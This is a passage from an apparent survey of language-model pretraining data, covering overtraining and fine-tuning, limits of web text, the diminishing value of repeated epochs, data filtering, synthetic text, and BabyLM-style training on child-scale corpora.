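### Replications and possible remedies

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found that fine-tuning also made models forget more when it started from copies saved later in pretraining. They traced much of the effect to developers lowering the learning rate during pretraining. A low rate lets a model settle where small changes to its parameters greatly change its predictions, a property called sharpness. In SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion), sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and jumped when the developers began to lower it. SmolLM3's forgetting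 after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

Rofin and colleagues conclude that the falling learning rate, rather than the number of tokens alone, drives overtraining, but they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. The small-model runs complicate this explanation because sensitivity grew with the number of tokens even though every run ended at the same learning rate. They do not rule it out, because longer runs also spent more steps at low rates. The practical advice is to fine-tune at the lowest rate at which the model still learns the new task, and to lower the pretraining rate for a shorter time or not at all.

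Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, repeated the OLMo-1B experiment with two instruction datasets and again found that ordinary fine-tuning gave worse results from later copies. They then made the change of task gradual, by minimizing a mixture of the two losses:

loss = (1 − α) × pretraining loss + α × fine-tuning loss

The weight α rises steadily from 0 to 1 early in fine-tuning. With this schedule, performance held steady or improved with longer pretraining, and the best result on one dataset came from the last pretraining checkpoint. Mixing in a constant share of pretraining text also helped. Ordinary fine-tuning had therefore been losing the gains from extra pretraining, which had not itself ruined the model. Both remedies need text like the original corpus, and the gradual method takes more compute at the start.

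*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) measures how far apart models end up after small disturbances to fine-tuning. Longer pretraining made small image models more stable in this test, but it did not consistently do so for language models, and sometimes made them less stable.

### Which kind of pretraining each case tests

The cases support different conclusions because they increased different things.

| What increased | Cases | Result |
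|---|---|---|
| Model size | Arithmetic in GPT-3, WiC in PaLM | Sudden rise |
| Model size | Prize tasks across GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM | Decline, often reversed in PaLM |
| Tokens processed | MMLU and C-Eval during pretraining | Rise below a certain loss |
| Tokens processed | Prize tasks during Anthropic's pretraining runs | Decline on several tasks |
| Tokens processed | OLMo-1B before fine-tuning | Better base model, worse fine-tuned model |

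GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM each used the same number of tokens for all their main sizes, so Wei and colleagues did not plot emergent abilities against the amount of text. (The 1-billion-parameter PaLM added for the prize tasks was trained on only 40 billion tokens.) The best-known jumps in ability therefore come from comparing models of different sizes, and they cannot show whether a model of fixed size would gain the same abilities from more text.

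McKenzie and colleagues tested longer training at a fixed model size, using 15 copies of each Anthropic model saved between 34 million and 400 billion training tokens. On NeQA, Hindsight Neglect and Pattern Match Suppression, scores fell with more tokens at every model size. On Memo Trap and Redefine, small models improved throughout, while large ones improved and then declined. On Resisting Correction, the largest model's score reversed direction more than once. Within this range, more training on ordinary text can make specific behaviors worse even when model size stays the same.

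The effect of more distinct text alone is harder to determine. The OLMo-1B comparison does not separate new text from repeated text. The small models in the controlled experiments probably trained on little repeated text, since C4 holds more tokens than their longest run used. One of the language models in the fine-tuning stability tests was trained for about 100 passes over its corpus, so its fragility could come from repetition.

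The closest evidence on corpus size comes from Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), cited by McKenzie and colleagues. Kim and colleagues tested whether pretrained models could use new words in grammatical contexts where the models had not seen those words, and models with larger pretraining corpora did worse. Other differences between the models could explain this correlation, but it conflicts with the expectation that more text always improves generalization.

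## 2022 to 2026: getting more from a limited supply of web text

The scaling formulas of 2022 imply that larger models need more fresh text. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 1 trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens. DCLM-Baseline, an open corpus of heavily filtered web pages, holds about 3.8 trillion, as Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) note in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. Developers can make up the difference by training on the same text several times, filtering less strictly, or generating more text with models. They can also choose better text, so that the model learns more from each token. Some of these methods reduce the amount of text a model needs, while others reduce only the compute.

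### How much public text there is

The best-known forecasts of when training will use up the supply of text come from the research group Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), the group counted about 10 trillion high-quality tokens and predicted that developers would exhaust them before 2026, and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens (90% confidence interval 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion) in *Will we run out of data?* and moved the expected date to 2028. They changed the estimate after findings that carefully filtered web pages can train better models than books and scientific papers, and that a model can go through the same text several times with little harm.

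Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) explain the calculation in the full paper, which they first released in 2022 and later updated. They start from the size of Google's index:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes per page ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Allowing for uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion tokens and a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The researchers judged that, after removing duplicates, developers could use 10% to 40% of this text without losing much performance, and that repeated training could multiply its value by up to five. For example, keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens and counting each one three times gives about 300 trillion, of which only about 100 trillion are distinct. The headline figure therefore already includes repetition.

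The largest corpora of 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and corpora had been growing by about 2.4 times a year. At that rate they would reach 300 trillion tokens in a little under four years. They would reach it sooner if developers overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends so that it is cheaper to run. Overtraining by a factor of 5 moves the date to 2027, and by a factor of 100 to 2025. OpenAI and Google did not report the corpus sizes of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so outsiders can only estimate how much of the available text the leading laboratories have used.

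Epoch AI's newest estimate, in *AI in 2030* (2025), changes little. It puts the stock of public text at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, which the largest training runs could use up before 2030 on current trends. The group does not expect this to stop the growth of training, because images, audio and video might expand the public stock tenfold or more, and models can generate text themselves. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, also from Epoch AI, puts the total, including those sources and repeated text, at 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens. The range is so wide partly because little is known about how useful video is for training a language model.

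Paying people to write more would be too expensive to help much. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words a year. That is roughly the scale of Common Crawl, but it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

### The falling value of repeated text

Before 2023, most developers of large language models trained on their corpus once, and some advised against repeating it. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested that advice in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on subsets of C4, repeating some subsets as many as 1,500 times. In one comparison, two models with 8.7 billion parameters each trained on about 178 billion tokens, but one made a single pass over distinct tokens and the other made four passes over 44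 billion. The second model's final loss was only 0.5% higher. Models trained for up to four passes also did about equally well on downstream tasks.

The researchers then adjusted the Chinchilla formula by replacing the number of tokens processed with a smaller, effective number:

effective tokens = *U* + *k* × *U* × (1 − e^(−*R*/*k*))

*U* is the number of distinct tokens, *R* is the number of repeats (one less than the number of passes), and *k* is a constant fitted at about 15. The table shows the formula's results for different numbers of passes.

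| Passes | Equivalent number of fresh passes | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.72 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 6.59 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 0.63 |
| 40 | 14.9 | 0.36 |

Under the formula, a corpus is never worth more than 16 times its size in new text, however long training lasts. Muennighoff and colleagues applied a similar discount to parameters, because a model far too large for its text wastes some of its capacity. They found that a developer with a fixed corpus should use extra compute both to enlarge the model and to make more passes over the text, with slightly more going to the passes.

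When there is very little text, repeating it can help a lot but can take far more compute. For a corpus of 100 million tokens, the Chinchilla rule recommends a model of about 7 million parameters. The researchers got the lowest loss with roughly 20 to 60 times as many parameters and 20 to 60 passes over the text, which cut the loss by more than half but took about 7,000 times the compute. A corpus of that size is realistic for Basque or Slovenian after filtering. Few developers would use that much compute for English, where they can still add text.

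Other kinds of text can also substitute for scarce text. Adding Python code to English doubled the effective number of tokens, even on tests only in English. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites similar evidence that good text in one language can partly replace missing text in another.

### When repetition does harm

The adjusted formula cannot represent a model that gets worse. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model for 44 passes, the loss rose partway through training, and the formula greatly underestimated it. *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (2023) called this problem multi-epoch degradation (an epoch is one pass) and found that it was worse in larger models. This seemed to conflict with the finding that four passes did almost no harm.

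Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, explain most of the conflict. They trained small models, mostly with 23 million to 361 million parameters, and compared each repeated run with runs on fresh text. The value of a repeated token is:

value = (*F* − *U*) / (*D* − *U*)

*F* is the number of fresh tokens that would have given the same loss, *U* is the number of distinct tokens, and *D* is the number of tokens processed. If a model trains on the same 1 billion tokens three times and reaches the same loss as one trained on 2.5 billion fresh tokens, the value is (2.5 − 1) / (3 − 1), or 0.75.

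On a second pass, a repeated token had between 0.87 and 1.02 times the value of a fresh one at every model size and training length. On later passes, its value depended on how many tokens the model processed per parameter. At up to 20 tokens per parameter, which includes the Chinchilla ratio, the average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four to five passes. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes. The value fell faster than the adjusted formula predicts, and about a quarter of the repeated runs that the researchers could compare did worse than a single pass over the same text.

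The cost of repeating text, compared with training on the same number of fresh tokens, closely followed this equation:

extra loss = 0.0203 × (*R* × *N* / *U*)^1.07

The result is in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text, and *N* is the number of parameters. For a model with 300 million parameters trained for four passes (*R* = 3), the extra loss with 600 million distinct tokens is 0.031 bits per byte, or about 0.09 on the per-token scale of the earlier formulas. With 3 billion distinct tokens it is 0.006, or about 0.02 per token. For a fixed corpus, the extra loss from each repeat therefore grows with model size. When Chai and Xiong held the corpus at 1 billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the text grew in proportion to the model, the best number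 stayed near four on web pages and near three on computer code.

Repeating one part of the corpus many times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spacing the same repeats across the run. Repetition did more harm with code than with books. Chai and Xiong did not use weight decay, which penalizes large parameter values and makes repetition less harmful. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which tuned the settings for scarce text, found that the best number of passes was 16 for a model of 140 million parameters, 8 for 257 million and 32 for 664 million.

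Most of these studies measured loss, so they don't show whether repeated text helps few-shot learning as much. The HyperCLOVA results suggest similar limits, since few-shot scores mostly held up at about 2.7 passes and fell sharply at 25.

### Duplicates, classifiers and pruning

Web archives contain many copies of the same pages, and developers usually delete the extras. Planned repetition is spread evenly over the corpus, while accidental duplication is concentrated in a few documents. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that duplication does the most damage when a moderately large part of the corpus appears many times. It apparently does less damage when a tiny set of pages is copied very often or a large set is copied a few times.

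After removing exact copies, developers can select among the remaining documents. *Spokes* (2026) compares random selection with two common methods, semantic deduplication and quality filtering. Semantic deduplication converts each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and removes documents whose numbers nearly match. Quality filtering scores every document, often with a small classifier trained to recognize educational or well-written pages, and keeps those above a threshold. Other methods use a model's perplexity to decide what to prune. Villalobos and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind in which the best corpus was about a tenth the size of the original crawl, and adding more of the rest appeared to be no better than repeating that tenth. They still consider selection a modest source of gains, smaller than the gain from tripling the text in the case they examined.

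Training on better text helps even when the number of tokens stays the same. T5 scored more than three points lower on SuperGLUE when Raffel and colleagues prepared its pretraining text without most of their filters. Muennighoff and colleagues found that filtering helps mainly when the original corpus is noisy. It's less clear what a developer should do when filtering leaves too little text for the whole training run.

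Mohri and colleagues tested this with the filters that the open DCLM project used to build its corpus. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, applied each filter, and trained models on every version, repeating the text as needed.

| Version of the sample | Share of tokens kept | Distinct tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100% | 670 million |
| Pages with common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
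| Pages without much internal repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| Pages identified as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb rules | 13% | 87 million |
| Full DCLM-Baseline filter | 2.1% | 14 million |

Losses were averaged over three held-out collections and compared at equal compute. The unfiltered text gave the highest loss of the six datasets when compute was low, but the lowest when there was enough compute and the model had at least 330 million parameters. The lowest loss overall, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text. A 15-million-parameter model seemed unlikely to do better on unfiltered text than on text from the four lighter filters, however long it trained.

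The filtered versions may have lost because they ran out of text, since the whole corpus was only 14 million tokens. The researchers wanted to reproduce that situation because a very large training run would also exhaust a heavily filtered version of the real web. To see how the result scales, they compared unfiltered text with RefinedWeb on samples of up to 10 billion tokens. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text overtook one trained on the filtered version after about one pass over 670 million unfiltered tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes.

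Mohri and colleagues extend this trend to the full 240 trillion tokens of the crawl and predict that unfiltered text would outperform filtered text at about 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP they cite for the largest pretraining runs. This threshold is very uncertain because they extrapolate from 10 billion tokens to a corpus 24,000 times larger. Their results favor filtering at today's compute budgets, though perhaps less strict filtering as compute grows.

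They also added junk to the sample. Strings of random letters did little harm to large models. Web pages with their words in random order helped a model of 330 million parameters, even when the shuffled pages outnumbered the intact ones. A shuffled page about France still puts "France" near "Paris", so a model can learn that the words are related. A small model has too little capacity to separate the useful signals from the noise. False statements that look like ordinary text would be a different problem, but when the researchers checked web pages related to four MMLU subjects, pages supporting the right answer were at least ten times as common as pages contradicting it.

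A developer can also keep the weaker text and tell the model which text is weak. *Introspective X Training* (2026) put a quality marker at the start of each document. Models trained on all the marked text did better than models trained only on the best of it, and the advantage grew with compute. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found the opposite in experiments with a smaller supply of German text. Several passes over a small, high-quality subset beat one pass over a larger, less filtered mixture, and gains continued through seven passes. Both findings can hold because the German models had a limited token budget, and filtering is most useful when compute is the main constraint.

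Benchmark scores can also overstate the benefit of a quality filter. Mohri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which filtering with a classifier raised benchmark scores without necessarily lowering the loss on high-quality text. If a classifier favors pages that resemble exam questions, part of the gain may be limited to similar tests.

### Text that models write

Developers can use a model to rewrite existing web pages in a clearer style, or to generate new lessons, exercises and solutions. Rewriting keeps most of the facts in the original page, while the content of new text depends on what the model learned in training. Microsoft's phi models, a series of small models that began in 2023, drew attention to generating new text. Their training text included textbook-style material written by a larger model, and they scored well for their size.

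The main worry about those scores was contamination. A large model may have seen a benchmark's questions during pretraining, and it can then write exercises that closely resemble them. Deleting training passages that share a long run of words with the test, as the GPT-3 team tried to do, does not remove reworded versions of its questions. Questions written after the training text are a better check.

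A more general worry is model collapse. If each model trains only on text from the previous one, the text becomes more uniform and less realistic with each generation, and rare facts and styles disappear first. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions an obscure custom. If a model reproduces that frequency perfectly and writes 1,000 new documents, the chance that none of them mentions the custom is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, the next model can't learn about the custom. A larger generated corpus would still lose some things, but only rarer ones.

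Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies in which mixing human and generated text reduces this problem. In the example, the custom never disappears if every new corpus keeps the original human documents, so generated text is safer as an addition to human text than as a replacement for it. Generated text also works best in areas such as mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can check the answers and the developer can discard wrong ones, but there is no comparable check for ordinary prose.

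Generated text could be plentiful. OpenAI's models were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 36.5 trillion a year. But generating text takes compute on top of what training uses, and sometimes several attempts are discarded for each one that passes a check.

By 2025, Epoch AI reported that the newest leading models were widely believed to use a lot of synthetic data, but the laboratories had published few details. Smaller developers have published more, and *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) gives the recipe for two models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters. In the first stage, both models made four passes over 570 billion tokens of filtered web text, equivalent to about 2.1 trillion fresh tokens under the adjusted formula. The second stage used about 1.26 trillion tokens, including 222 billion of synthetic web text as well as synthetic reasoning, code and mathematics.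 The developers chose repetition because they had earlier found that repeated passes over good text could beat one pass over a larger, weaker corpus. The recipe shows how developers combine these methods, but not how much the synthetic data contributed, because several things changed at once.

Nvidia, whose open datasets supplied the text for both stages, also treats synthetic data as a way past the limits of web text. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, a lecture that Nvidia researcher Tramel (2026) gave at Berkeley in February 2026, has sections on whether training on generated text makes models collapse, on expanding existing data, and on generating code and reasoning.

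### Data against model design, 2019 to 2025

Patel and Han measured the contribution of better corpora to progress in pretraining in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (September 2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one openly published recipe for building and training a model and one public corpus. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and differed in network design, optimizer and learning rate. The corpora ranged from OpenWebText, which holds about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had endorsed, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection selected by a classifier trained to predict which text improves a model.

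They then trained combinations of recipes and corpora from different years, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because the models had trained on different text and comparing their losses would have been unfair. At the largest budget, the newest corpus reached a given score with 12.0 times less compute than the oldest, and the newest recipe with 3.7 times less. The gains were mostly independent. A model that added the effects of corpus and recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the gains were fully independent, together they would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 44.

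The twelvefold gain probably comes more from the quality of the text than from its quantity. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, the Chinchilla ratio gives a model of about 290 million parameters trained on 5.8 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText holds more than that, so none of the corpora would have run out. If model size and tokens both shrink as compute falls, 12 times less compute means about 3.5 times fewer tokens processed. But the developer of the newer corpus had to search a far larger collection of pages to find those tokens.

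Patel and Han warn that the result may not hold for large models, since the compute budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP is about 50 million times smaller than that of the largest pretraining runs. A small model has little capacity, so the choice of training text matters a great deal, whereas a large model may be able to use almost any text. The leading laboratories also overtrain their models, by as much as 100 times according to Patel and Han, and aggressive filtering would force such runs to repeat the remaining text dozens of times. They also argue that the 3.7 figure understates the value of work on model design, because much of that work made larger training runs possible by keeping training stable or saving memory. They did not test synthetic text, which could matter a lot if laboratories are running short of pages to filter.

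### Which methods save text

The methods differ in whether they save distinct human text, compute or neither.

| Method | Distinct human text needed | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four passes | Half to a quarter as much | About the same, or slightly more |
| Dozens of passes with a larger model | Far less | Far more |
| Adding code to English | About half as much English | About the same |
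| Strict quality filtering | More raw pages for each token used | Less, at small and medium budgets |
| Synthetic text | Less, mainly where answers can be checked | More, because a model must write it |

Filtering lets a model reach the same score after processing fewer tokens, but it discards most of the available text. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the Chinchilla ratio would process about 41 trillion tokens, or nearly 11 passes over DCLM-Baseline. By the adjusted formula, those passes would be worth about as much as one pass over a dataset eight times as large, and Chai and Xiong's results for small models suggest they would be worth less. A laboratory training at that scale would therefore probably have to loosen its filters, add synthetic text, or use sources that the open corpora lack.

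## 2023 to 2026: training on the amount of language a child hears

Children learn to talk from far less language than developers use to pretrain a model, which has encouraged researchers to look for methods that need less text. Since 2023, many groups have trained models on 10 million to 100 million words, roughly what a child hears. The best of these models come close to human scores on grammar tests, but they have little knowledge of the world and are poor at learning from examples in a prompt.

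### Words heard and words read

Children hear between 2 million and 7 million words a year, according to the estimate Warstadt and colleagues used when they set up the BabyLM Challenge. By age 12, they have heard between 24 million and 84 million. The corpora of recent models exceed 10 trillion words, according to *BabyBabelLM* (Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues, 2025). That is at least 100,000 times as many as a child hears by age 12.

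The ratio depends on the age chosen. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, cite studies in which children process grammar much as adults do by age five, after hearing about 50 million words. The yearly estimate above gives at most 35 million by that age, so all these counts are rough.

Counting words also leaves out much of what a child learns from. Parents point, gesture and talk about things the child can see, so a word from a parent may teach more than a word from the television. Sight can't be essential, because blind children learn language largely without difficulty, but it may help. Mueller, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, note that children learn concrete nouns more easily than abstract ones. Children also speak and get replies.

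Another objection is that children may be born with useful biases. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, cite evidence that babies tend to track objects and look for causes, whereas a new network starts from random parameters. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children are also born with constraints specific to language, because the sentences they hear fit endlessly many grammars, yet they reliably arrive at the right one. If pretraining has to supply biases that children are born with, part of the gap in word count between models and children reflects their different starting points and is weak evidence of how well each learns from language.

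### A grammatical rule learned from speech to children

Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, tested whether simpler text leads a model to prefer grammatical rules sooner. They fine-tuned models with the T5 architecture on 100,000 examples of one of two tasks. The first was the question task described earlier, in which a model can learn to move either the main auxiliary verb or the first one. The second was turning active sentences into passive ones. In the training examples for this task, the object was always the second noun, so a model could find it by grammar or by counting. The two rules gave different answers on the test sentences. Given "The salamander behind the ravens applauded the peacock", a model that uses grammar starts its answer with "The peacock", while one that counts nouns starts with "The ravens".

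For the main experiment, Mueller and Linzen pretrained a network with 75 million parameters on different kinds of text. After 5 million words of transcribed speech to children, it chose the right auxiliary in 73% of the question tests. Models trained on web pages or Simple English Wikipedia needed 100 million words to get more than half right, and models trained on ordinary Wikipedia needed 1 billion. Mueller and Linzen describe the reduction in training text as an order of magnitude, but it was larger on this test. The passive task was easier and showed the same pattern more weakly.

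They suggest this is because speech to children uses fewer different words, so each one recurs in more contexts, and because its short sentences have a clear structure. But adding the 5 million words of speech to 100 million words of web text lowered accuracy from 67% to 60%.

Accuracy also depended on the network's depth and width. In models pretrained on speech to children, going from 2 to 8 layers raised accuracy from 49% to 73%, but widening the 8-layer network from 75 million to 268 million parameters lowered it to 57%. T5 models pretrained on 34 billion words of web text also gained more from depth than from width. Extra layers may help a network build phrases out of smaller phrases, one layer at a time.

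The experiment somewhat favored speech to children, because Mueller and Linzen chose the pretraining length that worked best for that corpus and also used it for Wikipedia. Later results are mixed. In the studies that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored the same on grammar tests whether the words came from speech to children or from Wikipedia. Other GPT-2 models did better with a child-oriented mixture than with Wikipedia. Small models trained only on speech to children failed to follow the grammatical rule for questions. Unlike T5, these small models had no separate stage of gap-filling pretraining, which may explain part of the difference.

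### The BabyLM Challenge

The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly contest based on the comparison with children. Entrants train a model from scratch on at most 10 million words (the "strict-small" track) or 100 million (the "strict" track). The smaller amount is roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years. In 2023 a third track allowed unlimited extra data other than text, such as images or audio.

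The organizers supplied a corpus in which 56% of the words came from transcribed or scripted speech. Film subtitles made up 31% of the corpus and speech to children only 5%. In 2024 the organizers raised the share of speech to children to 29% and let entrants choose their own text within the word limit.

The main grammar test is BLiMP, the sentence-pair test that Zhang and colleagues gave the RoBERTa models in 2020. Entrants also fine-tuned their models on tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE. The 2023 contest included MSGS, the test of whether models favor linguistic or surface rules. In 2024 the organizers added EWoK, a test of everyday knowledge of the world in which models judge which of two sentences is more plausible. Guessing gives 50% on EWoK and on BLiMP.

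The table shows the winners' percentage scores alongside the organizers' best baselines and two models pretrained on far more text. People score about 89% on BLiMP.

| Model | Pretraining text | BLiMP | Fine-tuned tasks | EWoK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 baseline | 10 million words | 63 | 62 | not used |
| ELC-BERT, 2023 winner | 10 million words | 80 | 74 | not used |
| 2023 baseline | 100 million words | 75 | 70 | not used |
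| ELC-BERT, 2023 winner | 100 million words | 85 | 78 | not used |
| 2024 baseline | 10 million words | 69.8 | 63.3 | 50.7 |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 winner | 10 million words | 81.2 | 76.5 | 54.6 |
| 2024 baseline | 100 million words | 69.2 | 68.4 | 51.9 |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 winner | 100 million words | 86.1 | 81.5 | 58.4 |
| RoBERTa | 30 billion words | 87 | 79 | not used |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | 84 | 84 | not used |

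ELC-BERT's overall score in 2023 was 0.74, against 0.71 for Llama 2, so the organizers could say that a model trained on 100 million words had beaten one trained on trillions. But that lead depended on MSGS, which counted for 20% of the overall score. ELC-BERT averaged 0.47 on MSGS against Llama 2's 0.26, a difference that adds 0.042 to the overall gap, more than the whole lead. Llama 2 also did the GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks from examples in its prompt, while the entrants fine-tuned their models. The tests also left out rare words, which helped the small models because they could not have learned them. The grammar result is more reliable, because the test involves no fine-tuning and ELC-BERT came within two points of RoBERTa.

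ELC-BERT's weighted mixing of layers was probably not the main reason it won. LTG-BERT, the simpler network it was built on, reached similar scores in later tests. LTG-BERT combines several earlier improvements to the transformer.

### How GPT-BERT learns from both directions

The 2024 winner, by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, combines next-token prediction with gap-filling. Next-token prediction trains a model on every token, using only the words before each one. In gap-filling, the model can use the words on both sides but learns only from the hidden tokens.

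The two kinds of model normally give their answers in different places. Take the sentence "Cats who eat mice are purring". A next-token model predicts "are" at the position of "mice", the last word it has read. If "are" is hidden, a gap-filling model predicts it at the position of the gap. Charpentier and Samuel moved the gap-filling answer one position to the left. In both exercises, the output at "mice" is now a prediction of "are", so the same network can learn from both. Training works as follows:

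1. Make two copies of the corpus.
2. Leave the first copy whole, but block each position from using later words. The network predicts the next token at every position.
3. In the second copy, hide some tokens and let every position use the whole passage. The network predicts each hidden token from the position before it.
4. Draw the training batches from both copies at a fixed ratio. One part next-token prediction to seven parts gap-filling worked well across the tests.
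5. Adjust the same parameters in both cases.

Another 2024 entry, AntLM, trained with 6 passes of next-token prediction, then 60 of gap-filling, then 6 more of next-token prediction. It also beat the baselines, though by a smaller margin than GPT-BERT did. Mueller and colleagues concluded that combining the two exercises clearly works better than using either alone.

Only about 10% of the words in GPT-BERT's training text were speech to children, despite the contest's name. The text came in equal parts from the official corpus, educational web pages, and Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-style passages written by a larger model. The total stayed within the contest's limit, but the model that wrote Cosmopedia had trained on far more text.

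### What repeated passes contributed

The rules originally limited the amount of distinct text but not the number of passes over it, and the winners used a lot of compute. Across the 64 models of 2024, those trained with more compute reliably scored higher. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), the organizers then introduced a limit of about ten passes because children do not hear every sentence hundreds of times and because well-funded groups had an advantage.

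GPT-BERT scored lower on BLiMP under the 2025 rules, which limited passes over the training text. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026) lists scores of 71.7 with 10 million words and 79.3 with 100 million. The 2024 versions had scored 81.2 and 86.1. Fewer passes are probably not the only cause, since the 2025 versions were tested purely as next-token models, which tend to do worse on BLiMP.

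The 2025 winner with 10 million words was a gap-filling model that changed which tokens it hid during training. It hid tokens less often once it could predict them, so more of each pass went to harder ones. It scored 71.4 on BLiMP, no better than GPT-BERT under the same limit, but its average over five tests was 56.0, compared with GPT-BERT's 54.4. Most of that lead came from a test of tracking changing facts in a passage. The winner with 100 million words was a diffusion model, which learns to restore text with varying amounts hidden, and its training concentrated on rare words.

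Methods modeled on childhood have helped less. Many entrants used curriculum learning, which presents text in order from simple to complex, but on average their models scored 3.6 points lower in 2024 (a difference just short of statistical significance). Adding explicit linguistic biases was associated with scores 7.3 points lower. New training objectives and new datasets were each associated with gains of more than 4 points.

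The contest also tried giving models some of what children get besides words. No 2024 entry trained on images and text beat the organizers' baselines. In 2025, models that learned by interacting with a teacher model did no better than those trained on text alone, and the organizers merged both tracks into the ordinary ones in 2026. These failures are weak evidence about whether sight and conversation help children. A network trained on pictures and captions can often solve its tasks using only one of the two.

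### Fixed text and unlimited compute

Developers with plenty of compute but little text need to find a good use for the compute. Gülbahar and colleagues trained ordinary transformers with 13 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 10 million to 100 million words, making ten passes over the text for each model. Training loss kept falling as the models grew, but scores on the grammar and word-prediction tests leveled off or fell when text was scarcest. Scores on a test of knowledge about the properties of things kept improving up to larger model sizes, probably because storing facts takes model capacity.

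Small networks also use their parameters inefficiently. In a 41-million-parameter model with a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens and internal vectors of 384 numbers, the table that turns tokens into vectors holds 32,768 × 384, or 12.6 million, parameters. A second table of the same size turns vectors back into tokens, and together the two hold about 60% of the model's parameters. Gülbahar and colleagues shrank both tables by passing the vectors through a narrower layer. They then applied a single block of the network 16 or 24 times instead of stacking different blocks, which adds computation without adding many parameters.

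Trained on 10 million words, the recursive model averaged 45.8 on three tests, against 45.1 for the best ordinary transformer. With 100 million words, a recursive model of 404 million parameters scored 63.9, and an ordinary one three times its size scored 63.5. The gains are small, but extra compute alone doesn't explain them, because ordinary models got worse when given the same compute through extra passes. The recursive model beat GPT-BERT's 2025 version on all five contest tests at 100 million words. At 10 million words, its average was 52.1, against the contest winner's 56.0.

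The NanoGPT Slowrun is a contest that fixes the corpus at 100 million tokens of web text, sets no limit on compute, and ranks entries by held-out loss. qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that an ensemble trained on those tokens matched a standard model trained on 1 billion. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained models, so some of their errors cancel out. This one had 18 billion parameters in total, split among models of 1.8 billion each. Each model was hundreds of times larger than the Chinchilla ratio recommends for 100 million tokens.

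This is the clearest case so far of compute replacing most of the training text, since the developers needed only a tenth of the distinct tokens. But they measured loss on web text, and a lower loss does not guarantee the same gain in grammar or few-shot learning. An ensemble also takes a lot of compute to use, because every member must process each prompt.

### Chinese and other languages

Most of this work has used English. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 18 teams trained models on at most 102 million Chinese words, with no limit on passes through the data. The tests covered language understanding, knowledge of written characters, and how well a model's internal activity predicts brain scans of people reading or listening. The entries scored nearly the same on the last test. The table gives average scores on the other two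 and includes two models trained on much larger corpora.

| Model | Pretraining text | Language understanding | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best small baseline | 102 million words | 57.7 | 51.9 |
| BabyDeBERTa-zh | Up to 102 million words | 61.0 | 55.7 |
| BabyDragon, overall winner | 93 million words | 60.0 | 91.6 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | Far more | 57.8 | 61.2 |
| BERT-base-Chinese | Far more | 66.0 | 57.1 |

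BabyDragon's developers added 6.8 million words of generated facts about how characters sound and how their parts fit together, which explains its lead on characters. Its knowledge of sound carried over to pairs of characters that the added text had not linked, but its knowledge of shape depended much more on whether the text had covered the character. Small models can therefore learn specific facts added to their training text, but they generalize better from some kinds of fact than from others.

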